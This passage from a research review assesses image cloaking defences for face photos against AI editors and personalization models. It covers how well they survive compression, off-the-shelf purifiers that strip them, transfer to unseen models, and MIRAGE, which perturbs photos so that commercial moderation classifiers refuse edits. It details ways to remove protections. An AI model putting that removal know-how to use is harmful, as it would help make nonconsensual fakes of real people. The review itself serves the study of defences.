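| FaceLock | 16.57 | 16.27 | 20.21 | 17.33 |

DF-RAP is designed to survive compression on social networks, and it does so fairly well. Resizing, which it was not designed to withstand, removes most of its effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence built to withstand one kind of processing remains fragile.

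They also stress that processing steps weaken protection more in sequence than alone, but their results support this only partly. Among the editing defences, only DF-RAP is clearly weaker after compression and resizing together than after the more damaging of the two alone. FaceLock is weakened less by both than by resizing alone. The claim holds better for the four defences they tested against talking-face generators, which animate a portrait to match a recording. With Silencer, the output's structural similarity to the unprotected result (1 means identical) rose from 0.47 to 0.60 after compression, 0.67 after resizing and 0.70 after both.

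FaceShield is the most relevant defence here because it targets the encoders that zero-shot systems use. Its scores barely changed, which is mildly encouraging, but PSNR compares whole images and can't show whether the face is still the owner's, and this test has no identity scores.

Xiong and colleagues give identity scores for IDGuardian, whose surrogate was the SDXL version of IP-Adapter. They processed the protected photos before giving them to each system. The last column gives the scores for Impress, a removal attack from 2023.

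| System | No protection | IDGuardian | After JPEG (quality 85) | After blur | After Impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.036 | 0.141 | 0.220 | 0.132 |
| IP-Adapter on SDXL | 0.582 | 0.126 | 0.340 | 0.376 | 0.329 |
| InfiniteID | 0.675 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.412 | 0.462 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.147 | 0.183 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.301 | 0.322 | 0.316 | 0.293 |
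| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.336 | 0.331 | 0.405 | 0.174 |

Mild compression, at quality 85, raised the score on the SDXL system from 0.126 to 0.340. IDGuardian had lowered the score by 0.456 before compression but lowered it by only 0.242 afterwards, a loss of nearly half the protection. At quality 70, the score averages about 0.40. Xiong and colleagues describe IDGuardian as robust to such processing, which seems generous. But 0.340 is still lower than the score with any older defence on that system, even with uncompressed photos (the best was AdvDM, at 0.398).

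The losses occur almost entirely on the two IP-Adapter systems. On the other four, compression changed the score little or even lowered it. The perturbation may have a finely tuned part, which works only on systems like the surrogate and breaks easily, and a cruder part that transfers to other systems and survives compression. Xiong and colleagues suggest another explanation for cases where a score fell, which is that compression damages the face itself. They didn't run unprotected photos through the same processing, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right. If compression alone lowers scores, IDGuardian's real losses are larger than the table shows.

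### Training the perturbation to survive processing

A defender can prepare for processing by including it in the computation. The technique is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Instead of optimising the perturbation on the photo as saved, the program optimises its average effect over several altered versions:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} L\big(T(x+\delta)\big)$$

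Each $T$ is an alteration such as a crop or a round of compression, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of them, and $L$ is the defender's score, which for VETO is the entropy of the editor's attention. Suppose one candidate perturbation scores 10 on the untouched photo and 0 once the photo is compressed, while another scores 6 and 5. Optimising for the untouched photo alone selects the first. EOT compares their averages, 5 and 5.5, and selects the second. IDProtector uses a narrow form of the same idea by randomly shifting the face-alignment matrix.

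Grebe and colleagues added expectation over transformation (EOT) to VETO, their defence against in-context editors. At every update, they score both the protected photo and a freshly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copy. Compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same and otherwise makes it jump. They therefore compute the score on the compressed image but calculate the gradient as if compression had changed nothing.

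They report relative edit success, which is the edit success rate for protected photos divided by the rate for unprotected photos after the same processing. At 100%, no protection is left. Xiong and colleagues lack this comparison with unprotected photos. All the figures are for FLUX.2. LPIPS measures how much the perturbation visibly changes the photo.

| Defence and budget | No processing | Average of crop, resize, rotation and JPEG | JPEG, then resizing | Purifier | LPIPS |
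|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO, 8/255 | 1% | 91% | 99% | 98% | 0.167 |
| VETO with EOT, 4/255 | 26% | 62% | 93% | 101% | 0.064 |
| VETO with EOT, 8/255 | 3% | 31% | 55% | 94% | 0.190 |
| VETO with EOT, 16/255 | 2% | 8% | 16% | 53% | 0.420 |
| DeContext with EOT, 32/255 | 36% | 41% | 50% | 67% | 0.272 |

At 8/255, EOT cuts the average share of otherwise successful edits that still work after a single processing step from 91% to 31%. The share is 55% after compression followed by resizing, which Grebe and colleagues use to approximate processing by social media sites. Optimisation included compression and resizing separately but never one after the other, which may explain part of the gap.

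EOT processes five images per update instead of one, so protecting a photo should take several times longer. At 4/255, it also weakens the protection of unprocessed photos, raising relative success from 4% to 26%, because so small a perturbation can't work for every version of the photo. The results at 16/255 look good, but the LPIPS is nearly eight times that of the original VETO at 4/255. The test was also fairly easy, because the crop, rotation, resizing and compression all fell within the ranges used during optimization.

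Xiong and colleagues' published algorithm for IDGuardian includes no processed copies of images, so adding expectation over transformation (EOT) might recover some of the protection it loses to compression. This would be easy to test.

### From artists' tools to general-purpose removal

Most removal attacks target tools that protect artists, such as Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes three of them. Impress looks for an image close to the protected one that a generator's autoencoder can reproduce faithfully, on the theory that perturbed images reproduce badly. Glaze's developers replied that it works less well against carefully tuned protection. Noisy Upscaling covers the perturbation with random noise, then uses a model that enlarges images to clean up the result. It worked better on flat, smooth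 artworks than on heavily textured ones, and in some cases viewers couldn't tell the cleaned picture from the unprotected original. Because anyone can run a public protection tool, LightShed's developers could make many pairs of clean and protected images. They used these to train a network to predict the perturbation, then subtracted the prediction.

LightShed works because these perturbations follow patterns that recur from image to image. Martin and colleagues found that applying Glaze and its sister tool Nightshade one after the other made the protection easier to detect. Tools like IDProtector may share this weakness because a single trained network produces every perturbation, although Martin and colleagues didn't examine IDProtector.

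These attacks took expertise to build, but Pleimling and colleagues argue that custom attacks are no longer needed. They cleaned protected images with unmodified image generators, four openly available and one commercial, that can all redraw an existing picture. The newer and larger models generally did better.

The breadth of the study is part of its appeal, with eight case studies covering six schemes. But four of the six are watermarks or tracing marks, whose job is to be detectable later and not to spoil a generator's output. Two schemes are protective perturbations in the sense used here:

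- UnGANable protects faces against older generators called GANs. Such an attacker first searches for the numbers that make the GAN reproduce the victim's face, then changes them to alter the picture. UnGANable spoils the search. On photos that it had fully protected, with a large budget of about 15/255, cleaning let the GAN recover a matching face in 78% of cases. A simple smoothing filter managed 63%.
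- Mist protects artworks against fine-tuning. After training on Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings, a generator's pictures counted as Van Gogh's style (by a classifier's top three guesses) only 1.3% of the time. An earlier specialised attack raised this to 48.2%, and the off-the-shelf model raised it to 74.6%.

Pleimling and colleagues also ran a small study in which people compared pictures of cats. In more than 80% of comparisons, participants judged pictures from a generator trained on photos cleaned by the commercial model to be better cats than pictures from one trained on photos that had never been protected. LightShed did much worse. The commercial model's result doesn't fully apply to portraits, because a cleaner that redraws a face more attractively may also change whose face it is.

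Watermark detection fell from 100% to 26% for one scheme, but only to 88% and 68% for two others.

Pleimling and colleagues then tried twice to make perturbations that survive their own attack by including a cleaning model in the loop that computes them. With UnGANable, the protection survived on 17% of the 17 test images, and the optimization score stopped improving after four rounds. With SIREN, which traces whether someone trained on an image, detection after cleaning still fell from 99% to zero.

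The conclusion that resistant perturbations are hard to make is fair, but two attempts can't show that they are impossible. In the UnGANable version, the program cleaned the image after each update, so the cleaning may have kept undoing the updates. A program that computed gradients through the cleaning step, as EOT does with resizing, might do better, but it would need far more memory.

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test, with 2,100 edits of celebrity portraits, objects and animals and six protections: PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, SDS, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint. The stronger of their two purifiers redraws the photo using an editor whose architecture differs from that of the defender's surrogate. They trained it on public images, none of them protected, so its success doesn't depend on knowing the defence.

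Purification brought edits of the protected photos closer to edits of the clean originals by 3 to 6 decibels of PSNR, so the squared error fell to between a half and a quarter. FID, which measures the distance between the two groups of pictures, fell by 50% to 70%. The purifier also typically beat earlier ones by about 2 decibels. This is good evidence for the paper's point about transfer, because the purifier's only advantage was that the perturbations weren't aimed at it.

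### What is known about zero-shot face protections

Neither Pleimling and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested a perturbation designed to counter zero-shot face models. UnGANable protects faces against GANs, and all six protections in the Zhao study target Stable Diffusion and its editing tools. The direct evidence on removal comes from three smaller tests.

Impress is the only deliberate attack on IDGuardian in Xiong and colleagues' table. On the SDXL system, it removed about 45% of the protection, roughly as much as mild compression did. Xiong and colleagues call Impress an adaptive attack, but it doesn't use any knowledge of how IDGuardian works. An attacker who knew that IDGuardian targets CLIP and FaceNet could remove more of the protection.

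Sun and colleagues built a purifier that needs little computation and no training, and compared it with three existing ones on photos protected with FaceShield. Faces generated from the purified photos had an average identity score of 0.58 to 0.70 when compared with faces generated from clean photos. The paper gives no score for photos that were protected but not purified, so it's impossible to tell how much of the likeness the purifiers recovered.

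Grebe and colleagues' purification results are for in-context editors. With perturbations of 8/255, even VETO with EOT gave almost no protection after purification, with relative success at 94%. Relative success fell to 53% only when the perturbations were increased to 16/255.

Perturbations aimed at a face encoder may or may not survive removal attempts. ArcFace receives only a shrunken version of the face, so a perturbation that fools it from a large photo must be fairly coarse, and compression tends to preserve coarse changes. A purifier that redraws the face may also make it look less like Alice. But people can still easily recognize Alice in the protected photo, and a good generator can redraw what a person sees. Until somebody runs a current purifier on photos protected by IDProtector, DLADiff or IDGuardian, it is safest to assume that removal works at least partly.

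### Making perturbations harder to remove

Kim and colleagues argue that designers have been aiming for the wrong property, and that to resist removal a perturbation should be irreversible as well as invisible, meaning that nobody who lacks the original can tell it apart from the photo. They examined how an image's energy is divided between coarse and fine patterns. In natural photos, the energy falls to about a quarter each time the patterns become twice as fine. Existing perturbations add extra energy to the fine patterns, where people don't notice it but software can detect it.

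BlurGuard blurs the perturbation, but not the photo, before adding it. It first divides the photo into regions such as face, hair and background, because rough areas can hide more fine detail than smooth ones. It then adjusts the blur in each region to keep this penalty small:

$$L_{\text{freq}} = \max_b \left| \log \frac{P_b(\hat{x})}{P_b(x)} \right|$$

$P_b$ is the image's energy in frequency band $b$. Suppose it rises from 100 to 110 in the coarse band and from 4 to 12 in the finest band. The natural logarithms of the ratios are 0.10 and 1.10, and the penalty is the larger of the two, 1.10. If blurring lowers the finest band to 5, the penalty falls to 0.22. The program always works on the band with the largest log ratio.

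Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard and earlier methods against an attacker who tries several removal methods on each image and keeps the best result. Measured by FID, BlurGuard kept up to 93% of its effect, while the best earlier method kept 48%. Letting the attacker choose makes this a harder test than most papers use, but the choice was limited to methods available in 2025. The test also measured the quality of edited pictures, not whether a face was recognisable. The later Pleimling and Zhao studies didn't include BlurGuard.

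Grebe and colleagues tested BlurGuard independently by adding it to two defences, VETO and DeContext. With VETO at an 8/255 budget, it cut relative edit success after resizing from 91% to 9%, matching EOT, but success was still 87% after compression, with or without resizing. At 16/255, it lowered success after purification from 84% to 65%, while EOT lowered it to 53%. With DeContext, it raised relative success on unprocessed photos from 39% to 88%, so the blur removed most of the protection even before any processing. BlurGuard seems to help with some defences and some kinds of processing, but the protection is well short of irreversible.

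Pleimling and colleagues also recommend coarse, low-frequency perturbations for future work, citing VINE, a watermark that hides its signal in coarse patterns and kept an 88% detection rate after cleaning. They then found that much of the signal sat near the picture's borders, where a trivial change destroyed it. Future designs could avoid that flaw, but people would still notice coarse patterns more easily than fine ones, especially on skin. Protection is also harder than watermarking because the perturbation has to push a large network into error, not just remain readable afterwards.

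### Raising the attacker's cost

The other reply accepts that perturbations can fail. Grebe and colleagues argue that lowering the chance of a successful edit is useful to a photo's owner even if some edits get through. A photo is safer if its perturbation stops nine out of ten casual attackers, even if a determined expert can remove it.

One test measured how often simply trying again defeats the protection. Over five attempts on the same protected photo with the same instruction, the chance that at least one edit succeeded rose from 3.3% to 7.3% for VETO and from 31.3% to 51.7% for DeContext. VETO holds up well against an attacker who only retries.

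The strength of this reply depends on how easy removal is, and it has become much easier. Sun and colleagues' purifier takes 1.3 seconds per photo on a consumer graphics card, compared with 17 seconds for one earlier method and almost seven minutes for another. IDGuardian needs 47 seconds to protect a photo, so removing a perturbation can now be much quicker than making one. Pleimling and colleagues believe that someone with little skill could carry out their attack. The developer of an abusive app could also build in a cleaning step, which would benefit every user without their knowing that perturbations exist.

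Pleimling and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both warn that weak protection can be worse than none because it gives a false sense of security. Someone who trusts a cloak may post photos she would otherwise have kept private, and she can't take them back when the cloak fails. Neither group tested whether people behave this way. The risk seems real for tools that promise safety, and smaller for tools that tell owners plainly the effect may not last.

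Grebe and colleagues suggest that owners use small perturbations for everyday photos and stronger, more visible ones for photos whose misuse would do serious harm. The strongest version of VETO they tried, with EOT at 16/255, still allowed about half of the normally successful edits after purification.

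## Protection against models the defender never saw

An attacker who can't remove a perturbation may be able to switch to a model it doesn't affect, including one released after the photo was posted.

Zhang and colleagues grade protections by how much the defender knew about the target system. A white-box defender computes the perturbation on the target system itself. A gray-box defender has one of its components, such as a public face encoder, and a black-box defender has only surrogate models. They treat black-box success as the most demanding level, since photo owners can rarely inspect the service that will process their photos.

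Neural networks still respond to faint patterns after a decade of new architectures, and Zhang and colleagues expect the protective approach to extend to later systems for as long as that weakness lasts. This is a good reason to think that defenders will be able to compute a new perturbation for each new model, but a much weaker reason for confidence in a photo that is already online, because that photo keeps its old perturbation and its owner has to rely on it transferring to the new model.

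### Why a perturbation carries over at all

In the linear example near the start, moving every colour value by 8/255 in the right direction shifted a score by about 0.94. Suppose Alice worked out those directions on her surrogate. Bob's model has slopes of the same size, but it agrees with the surrogate about the direction for only a share $p$ of the values. Those values push Bob's score down and the rest push it up, so the total shift is

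$$0.94 \times (2p - 1)$$

If $p$ is 1, Alice gets the full effect. At 0.9 the shift is 0.75. At 0.55 it is about 0.09, a tenth of the full effect but roughly 40 times the shift from random noise of the same strength. At 0.5 there is no shift. Real networks aren't linear, but transfer between them is also a matter of degree, for much the same reason.

Agreement is complete when Bob's system contains the same frozen network that Alice used, such as when two generators encode faces with the same version of ArcFace. It stays high when Bob's model is a compressed or lightly retrained copy of Alice's surrogate, because most of the weights barely change. Agreement is lower between separately trained networks, but usually above chance, because similar data and training objectives lead them to rely on similar patterns.

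A perturbation should transfer less well when a developer replaces the encoder, trains a new generator from scratch, or changes how the software crops and resizes the photo. Alice can improve her odds by computing the perturbation against several models at once, which favours directions the models share.

### Copies and relatives of the same editor

People who run an open editor themselves often use a compressed or modified copy. Grebe and colleagues computed VETO perturbations on a compressed version of FLUX.2 at a budget of 4/255, then tested the same protected photos on four other versions. They measured edit success rates on the 300 VetoBench tasks.

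| Version of FLUX.2 | No protection | VETO |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed version used for the computation | 81.00% | 3.33% |
| Full-precision original | 76.67% | 6.00% |
| Turbo, with an add-on for faster generation | 76.67% | 4.33% |
| With an add-on for Berthe Morisot's painting style | 66.67% | 1.33% |
| Klein-4B, a smaller model | 70.00% | 4.33% |

The results in the middle three rows are expected from shared weights. The Klein-4B result is more surprising because that model belongs to the same family but isn't a direct descendant of the one Grebe and colleagues used. A common autoencoder or similar training might explain the transfer, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

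Older generators show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues computed six kinds of protection on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 16/255, then edited the protected photos with versions 1.5 and 2.0 and compared each edit with the edit of the clean photo. The PSNR was 13.8 to 16.0 decibels on version 1.5 and 13.9 to 15.7 on version 2.0, so the protections disrupted the newer version about as much as the one they targeted. Compressing an unprotected photo gave 22.2 decibels on version 1.5 and 21.6 on version 2.0.

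Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that perturbations generalise poorly between architectures, largely because an editor with a different design could rebuild the photos without the protection. The two findings are compatible, since perturbations seem to survive a change of model version but lose much of their effect when the attacker switches to an unrelated design.

### One perturbation for two editors

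An owner who can't count on transfer can aim at several editors directly. To protect one photo against both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, Grebe and colleagues compute each editor's gradient, scale the two to the same average size, and follow their mean:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{g_1}{\text{mean}|g_1|} + \frac{g_2}{\text{mean}|g_2|}\right)$$

Without the scaling, the editor with larger slopes would dominate. Suppose the slopes average 100 in size for one editor and 1 for the other, and the slopes for one colour value are +200 and −3. Their sum is 197, so the value would move in the direction that works against the first editor. Dividing each slope by its editor's average size gives +2 and −3, with a mean of −0.5, so the value instead moves in the direction that works against the second editor, whose scaled slope is larger.

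With the shared perturbation at 8/255, the edit success rate was 1.00% on FLUX.2 and 22.33% on FIBO-Edit, compared with 58.00% on FIBO-Edit without protection. Doubling the number of updates lowered the FIBO-Edit rate only to 20.33%. The low rates given earlier for the shared perturbation (1.67% on FLUX.2 and 7.67% on FIBO-Edit) required a budget of 12/255, and further updates gave no consistent improvement.

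The shared perturbation is more visible than one made for FLUX.2 alone. FLUX.2 needs only 4/255, with an LPIPS of 0.054, while the shared version uses 12/255 and has an LPIPS of 0.263. But FIBO-Edit alone also needs 12/255, so the harder editor seems to determine the perturbation size, and covering the easier one as well adds almost nothing to it. It is unclear whether this would hold for five or ten editors. Each editor needs its own graphics processor in this setup, and the defender must have its weights, which rules out closed services.

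### New generators, familiar encoders

Defences aimed at a face encoder transfer more easily to new generators that use the same encoder. Song and colleagues tested photos protected with IDProtector on eight systems that they had left out of its training. The table gives ArcFace identity scores on celebrity portraits.

| System | No protection | IDProtector | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter FaceID | 0.565 | 0.153 | 73% |
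| IP-Adapter FaceID Plus | 0.644 | 0.217 | 66% |
| IP-Adapter FaceID Portrait | 0.129 | 0.052 | 60% |
| IP-Adapter FaceID on SDXL | 0.523 | 0.132 | 75% |
| IP-Adapter on FLUX | 0.054 | 0.029 | 46% |
| StoryMaker | 0.572 | 0.193 | 66% |
| Midjourney | 0.199 | 0.098 | 51% |
| Jing Gou | 0.672 | 0.131 | 81% |

IDProtector cut likeness scores by 46% to 81% on the new systems, compared with about 50% to 70% on the four used in training, so it lost little. Although the generators were new, IDProtector had already trained against most of the encoders. The FaceID systems use ArcFace, and StoryMaker uses ArcFace and CLIP. FLUX could have tested a different kind of generator, but its score without protection was so low that there was hardly any likeness to protect.

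IDGuardian gives better evidence that protection can carry over to unseen models. Its perturbations, which Xiong and colleagues computed on an SDXL version of IP-Adapter, still cut the score of InfiniteYou, which runs on a FLUX generator, from 0.673 to 0.301. On a second set of celebrity portraits, the average over the same three face-recognition networks fell from 0.658 to 0.321, so the result doesn't depend on one set of photos.

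InfiniteYou is probably a zero-shot system, although Xiong and colleagues list it with DreamBooth as a method that trains on the victim's photos. Attacking only the encoders cut InfiniteYou's score by 29% and DreamBooth's by 5%, and a system that learned the face through fine-tuning should have behaved like DreamBooth. If InfiniteYou is zero-shot, the result is good news for photo owners, because the perturbation worked across two very different generators without any fine-tuning to disrupt.

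The average scores also hardly changed when Xiong and colleagues recomputed the perturbations on a different surrogate, a version of IP-Adapter for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. InfiniteID went from 0.444 to 0.448 and InfiniteYou from 0.301 to 0.324. Even IP-Adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which now matched the surrogate, only went from 0.036 to 0.040. The surrogate's generator evidently matters little, so the transfer probably depends on the face encoders, which were the same both times.

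### Commercial services

Outsiders don't know which encoder a closed service uses, or whether it uses one. IDProtector's results on Jing Gou suggest that the service used something close to ArcFace. Midjourney's score halved, but its unprotected pictures resembled the person so little (0.199) that the drop is hard to interpret. Song and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, and both services may have changed since.

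The evidence for IDGuardian is weaker. Xiong and colleagues tested it on Seedream 4.0, Qwen-Image, Kling and Ihuiwa, but they give example pictures instead of scores. In the main text, they say it consistently suppresses the person's identity. In the appendix, which contains the pictures, they claim only "a certain degree of defense", which is the safer description.

*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several older protections transfer to closed image editors. The protections were computed on FLUX.2 Klein-4B and included BlurGuard, two versions of PhotoGuard, and TDAE, which was designed to transfer between generators. They damaged edits on the local FLUX model but had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine, which returned high-quality pictures.

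None of those older methods attacks a face encoder or the attention mechanism, which VETO and DeContext target. The test also used a small surrogate model. So the test doesn't rule out transfer from the newer defences, but anyone who claims that they transfer now needs to show it.

### Making a hosted service refuse

MIRAGE (Nasery et al.) instead targets the moderation classifiers that commercial editors run on uploaded photos before editing them. These editors refuse to edit a photo if the classifier flags it as, for example, sexual or violent. MIRAGE perturbs an ordinary photo so that the classifier flags it by mistake, and the service then refuses every edit, whatever the attacker types.

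The classifiers are closed too, so MIRAGE uses a group of public models as surrogates. Most are relatives of CLIP, and some are open moderation models. The core of the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_i \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y \in T} \cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\, F_i(y)\big)$$

Each $F_i$ is a surrogate, and $T$ is a small set of forbidden examples. In the main tests, $T$ contains five sexually explicit images and three text descriptions. IDProtector pushes a photo's embedding away from the original, while MIRAGE pulls it toward these examples. Because the surrogates accept only small images, the program also scores random full-resolution pieces of the photo. At 8/255, adding these pieces raised Grok's refusal rate from 17% to 75%.

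At 16/255, more than 88% of requests failed on all three services, and GPT-Image refused almost all of them. For the photos of people, the instruction was to put the person in an office, which a service would normally accept. Attacking a classifier is probably easier than attacking a generator because all the classifiers have roughly the same job. Nasery and colleagues add that companies have reason to tolerate false alarms, since producing a harmful picture hurts them more than refusing a customer.

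Moderate image processing weakened the protection only slightly. The lowest refusal rate was 72%, on GPT-Image after a simulated social-media crop. Informed attackers were more successful, and one with access to similar public models cut refusals to 12.5% on Gemini and Grok, although an AI judge found that the edited pictures then showed a different person.

MIRAGE does almost nothing against a model that the attacker runs on his own computer, because there is no moderation step to trigger and the perturbation wasn't computed to disturb the generator. Grebe and colleagues make the same objection and designed VETO for that attacker, but VETO needs an editor's weights. Nasery and colleagues report promising early results from adding a PhotoGuard-style term to MIRAGE to cover local models, but the image's owner would have to know which local model the attacker will use.

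For nonconsensual intimate images, the lack of protection against locally run models is the more serious gap. A hosted service that screens photos should already refuse many requests for nude pictures, even if it misses some. MIRAGE adds the most protection when a request looks harmless to a filter but would still hurt the person shown, such as a request for a fabricated scene with an ex-partner.

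The trick could also lead a social network that screens uploads with a similar classifier to block the photo or flag the owner's account. A false alarm about sexual content could have serious consequences for a parent posting a picture of a child.

### Models released after the photo

A hosted service can change its models and filters without telling anyone. Nasery and colleagues saw MIRAGE's success on Grok change significantly between early and mid-June 2026, and reran all their experiments on June 10 to get consistent results. A photo's owner can check that a service refuses it on the day she posts it, but she would have to keep checking afterward.

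Researchers mostly tested models that already existed when they designed their defences. InfiniteYou is an accidental exception because it appeared in 2025, after IDProtector. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, IDProtector lowered InfiniteYou's identity score from 0.673 to 0.541, a 20% drop, and AdvDM, from 2023, lowered it by 16%. The older perturbations therefore had some effect on a later system, but a score of 0.541 is still a close likeness. Any disturbance to the photo might have caused some of the drop, and the test did not include random noise for comparison.

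Newer editors also accept several photos at once. Grebe and colleagues show an example in which protecting one person's photo spoiled a fabricated scene with a second person, whose photo was unprotected. Defense is harder when the attacker also supplies a clean photo of the protected person.

These papers include no tests on the hosted models of autumn 2026, and none follows a fixed set of protected photos as new models come out. With little effort, researchers could save a few hundred protected portraits, run them through each new editor, and record how quickly the scores rise back toward the unprotected level. Photos protected with IDProtector's 2024 network would be a good place to start, because its developers could not have planned for the models released in the two years since.

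## What counts as protecting a person

Comparing scores across models is useful only if the scores reflect what matters to Alice. She doesn't want anyone to make a picture that passes for her, or one that hurts her in some other way. Researchers measure something narrower, usually the average similarity between two face vectors or the share of edits that a judge accepts.

### What the identity score leaves out

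An identity score leaves out every picture in which software finds no face. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fragile by Design* (2026), tested four defences against fine-tuning on photos of one person, with 30 generated pictures per prompt. When the prompt asked for a portrait and Anti-DreamBooth protected the photos, the software found no face in 27 of the 30 pictures, so the identity score of 0.19 is an average over three faces. With SimAC, it found no face in any of the 30, and the paper reports no score.

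Skipping pictures without a detected face can also make a defence look worse than it is. If it leaves no detectable face in eight of ten pictures and the other two are good likenesses that score 0.6, the identity score is still 0.6. The score should therefore be read alongside the share of pictures in which software finds a face, though people may see a face that the software misses.

Average scores also hide how much the pictures vary. Ten pictures that each score 0.2 have the same average as eight at 0.05 and two at 0.8. Bob would much prefer the uneven batch, because he can keep the two close likenesses and delete the rest. The share of pictures above a fixed score would show the difference, but the defence papers mostly report averages.

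The choice of face-recognition network can greatly change the result. Xiong and colleagues scored seven personalization systems on unprotected celebrity portraits. PhotoMaker was the best of the seven at preserving identity according to ArcFace (0.693) and the worst according to VGG-Face (0.261). IDGuardian then cut PhotoMaker's score by 52% on ArcFace and by 24% on VGG-Face. Each network has its own scale, so the same score can mean different things on different networks. Averaging the three networks' scores reduces the effect of each one's quirks, but the average has no obvious cutoff for "the same person".

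A network like ArcFace also works from a tight crop of the face. Alice's friends would recognise her partly by her hair, build, tattoos or living room, most of which lie outside the crop.

### What people see

It would be useful to know at what score people say that two pictures show the same person. Researchers could find out by showing viewers pairs of faces at each score and counting the yes answers. The human studies in these papers mostly measured something else. For example, in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), Mi, Tang and colleagues asked 50 people whether generated pictures were synthetic. Their defence, VCPro, targets fine-tuning.

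| Study | What viewers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | How many of six pictures show the right person | 3.70 without protection, 1.16 with Anti-DreamBooth |
| Xiong and colleagues | Which defence's picture looks least like the person | IDGuardian's, in 92% of answers |
| Mi and colleagues | Whether a picture is synthetic | Yes for 95.7% to 100% of pictures with VCPro |
| Jia and colleagues | How distorted a picture is, from 5 (like the output from clean photos) down to 1 | 1.57 with DLADiff, 2.63 with Anti-DreamBooth, on celebrity portraits |

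Le and colleagues come closest to measuring whether a person is protected. Their viewers recognised the person in 62% of pictures made from clean photos and 19% of those made from protected ones, so about one in five still worked for the attacker. They tested DreamBooth, and the zero-shot papers need an equivalent test.

The question about synthetic pictures sets a much lower bar. Mi and colleagues reason that a picture with clear signs of protection will look artificial to people. By this measure, a sexual picture of Alice with blotchy skin would count as a success for the defence, even if it plainly showed her.

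The viewers were also probably strangers to the people in the photos. People recognise familiar faces much more easily, so these studies may understate how often a colleague or relative would recognise the person shown.

### How far to trust an AI judge

The edit success rate for in-context editors usually depends on an AI judge. Grebe and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, against ten student and research assistants, who rated 9,000 edited pictures, with one rater per picture, without knowing which defence had been used for each one. The table shows edit success rates for some of the conditions.

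| Test and editor | Defence | AI judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit, FLUX.2 | None | 78.67% | 67.33% |
| | DeContext | 24.33% | 36.67% |
| | VETO | 2.67% | 1.67% |
| EditBench, FIBO-Edit | None | 70.67% | 79.67% |
| | PhotoGuard | 50.00% | 73.33% |
| | VETO | 17.67% | 19.00% |
| VetoBench, same scene, FIBO-Edit | None | 67.33% | 86.00% |
| | EditShield | 10.67% | 38.00% |
| | DeContext | 5.33% | 20.00% |
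| | VETO | 5.33% | 12.67% |

The DeContext result on AnyEdit matters more than the 12-point gap suggests, because people also accepted fewer of the unprotected edits. DeContext stopped 69% of the edits that would otherwise have succeeded by the AI judge's count, but only 46% by the human count. On FIBO-Edit, people accepted more edits than Gemini did for every defence, so the published AI figures there probably overstate protection. The defences ranked in nearly the same order under human and AI judging.

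Part of the gap may come from Gemini receiving more guidance than the human raters, who had only the two pictures and the instruction. Gemini also received written descriptions of the original scene and the intended result, along with directions to reject partly completed edits.

People also disagree with one another. In a smaller study, five raters judged the same 300 pictures, and pairs of raters agreed 82.1% of the time on average. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87.0% of the pictures, so it did about as well as a typical person. Qwen3-VL agreed with the majority on only 71.9% of the 285 pictures for which it gave a usable answer, and on 61.7% of those from FIBO-Edit. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a Qwen3-VL judge for Copying as Defense, so their FIBO-Edit figures need extra caution.

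Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every edit fails. Grebe and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side answers yes. For VETO on FLUX.2, Gemini called all 30 edits failures and people called 29 of them failures. They agreed on 96.7% of the edits, but a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people just as often, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini's kappa was 0.60 across all 300 pictures, and Qwen3-VL's was 0.37 across its 285.

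### One success is enough

An edit success rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can run the editor many times. If each attempt succeeds 6% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.94^n$, which reaches 71% after 20 attempts. But a 6% rate could also mean that the editor always succeeds on 6% of photos and never on the others, in which case repeated attempts don't help.

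The truth seems to lie between these extremes, judging by Grebe and colleagues' five-attempt test on the 300 VetoBench tasks. The rows marked "if independent" show the rates predicted from the first attempt's rate.

| Share of tasks with at least one success | 1 attempt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO, observed | 3.3% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| VETO, if independent | 3.3% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 12.7% | 15.6% |
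| DeContext, observed | 31.3% | 41.0% | 43.7% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| DeContext, if independent | 31.3% | 52.8% | 67.6% | 77.8% | 84.7% |

Both defences held up better than they would have if attempts succeeded independently of one another. With VETO, the second attempt succeeded on seven new tasks and the fifth on only one, so most photos that were protected at first stayed protected. Any estimate for twenty attempts would be a guess, but the attack success rate against VETO should be well below 71%.

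This is reassuring about one photo and one instruction, but Bob can also reword the request or pick another photo, and different photos of Alice may behave more like independent attempts. With VETO, 3% of the tasks meant to damage someone's reputation succeeded at least once in five tries. If that rate applied separately to each of 20 protected photos, Bob would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one picture he wanted. At DeContext's rate of 33%, he would almost certainly get one.

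### The photo nobody protected

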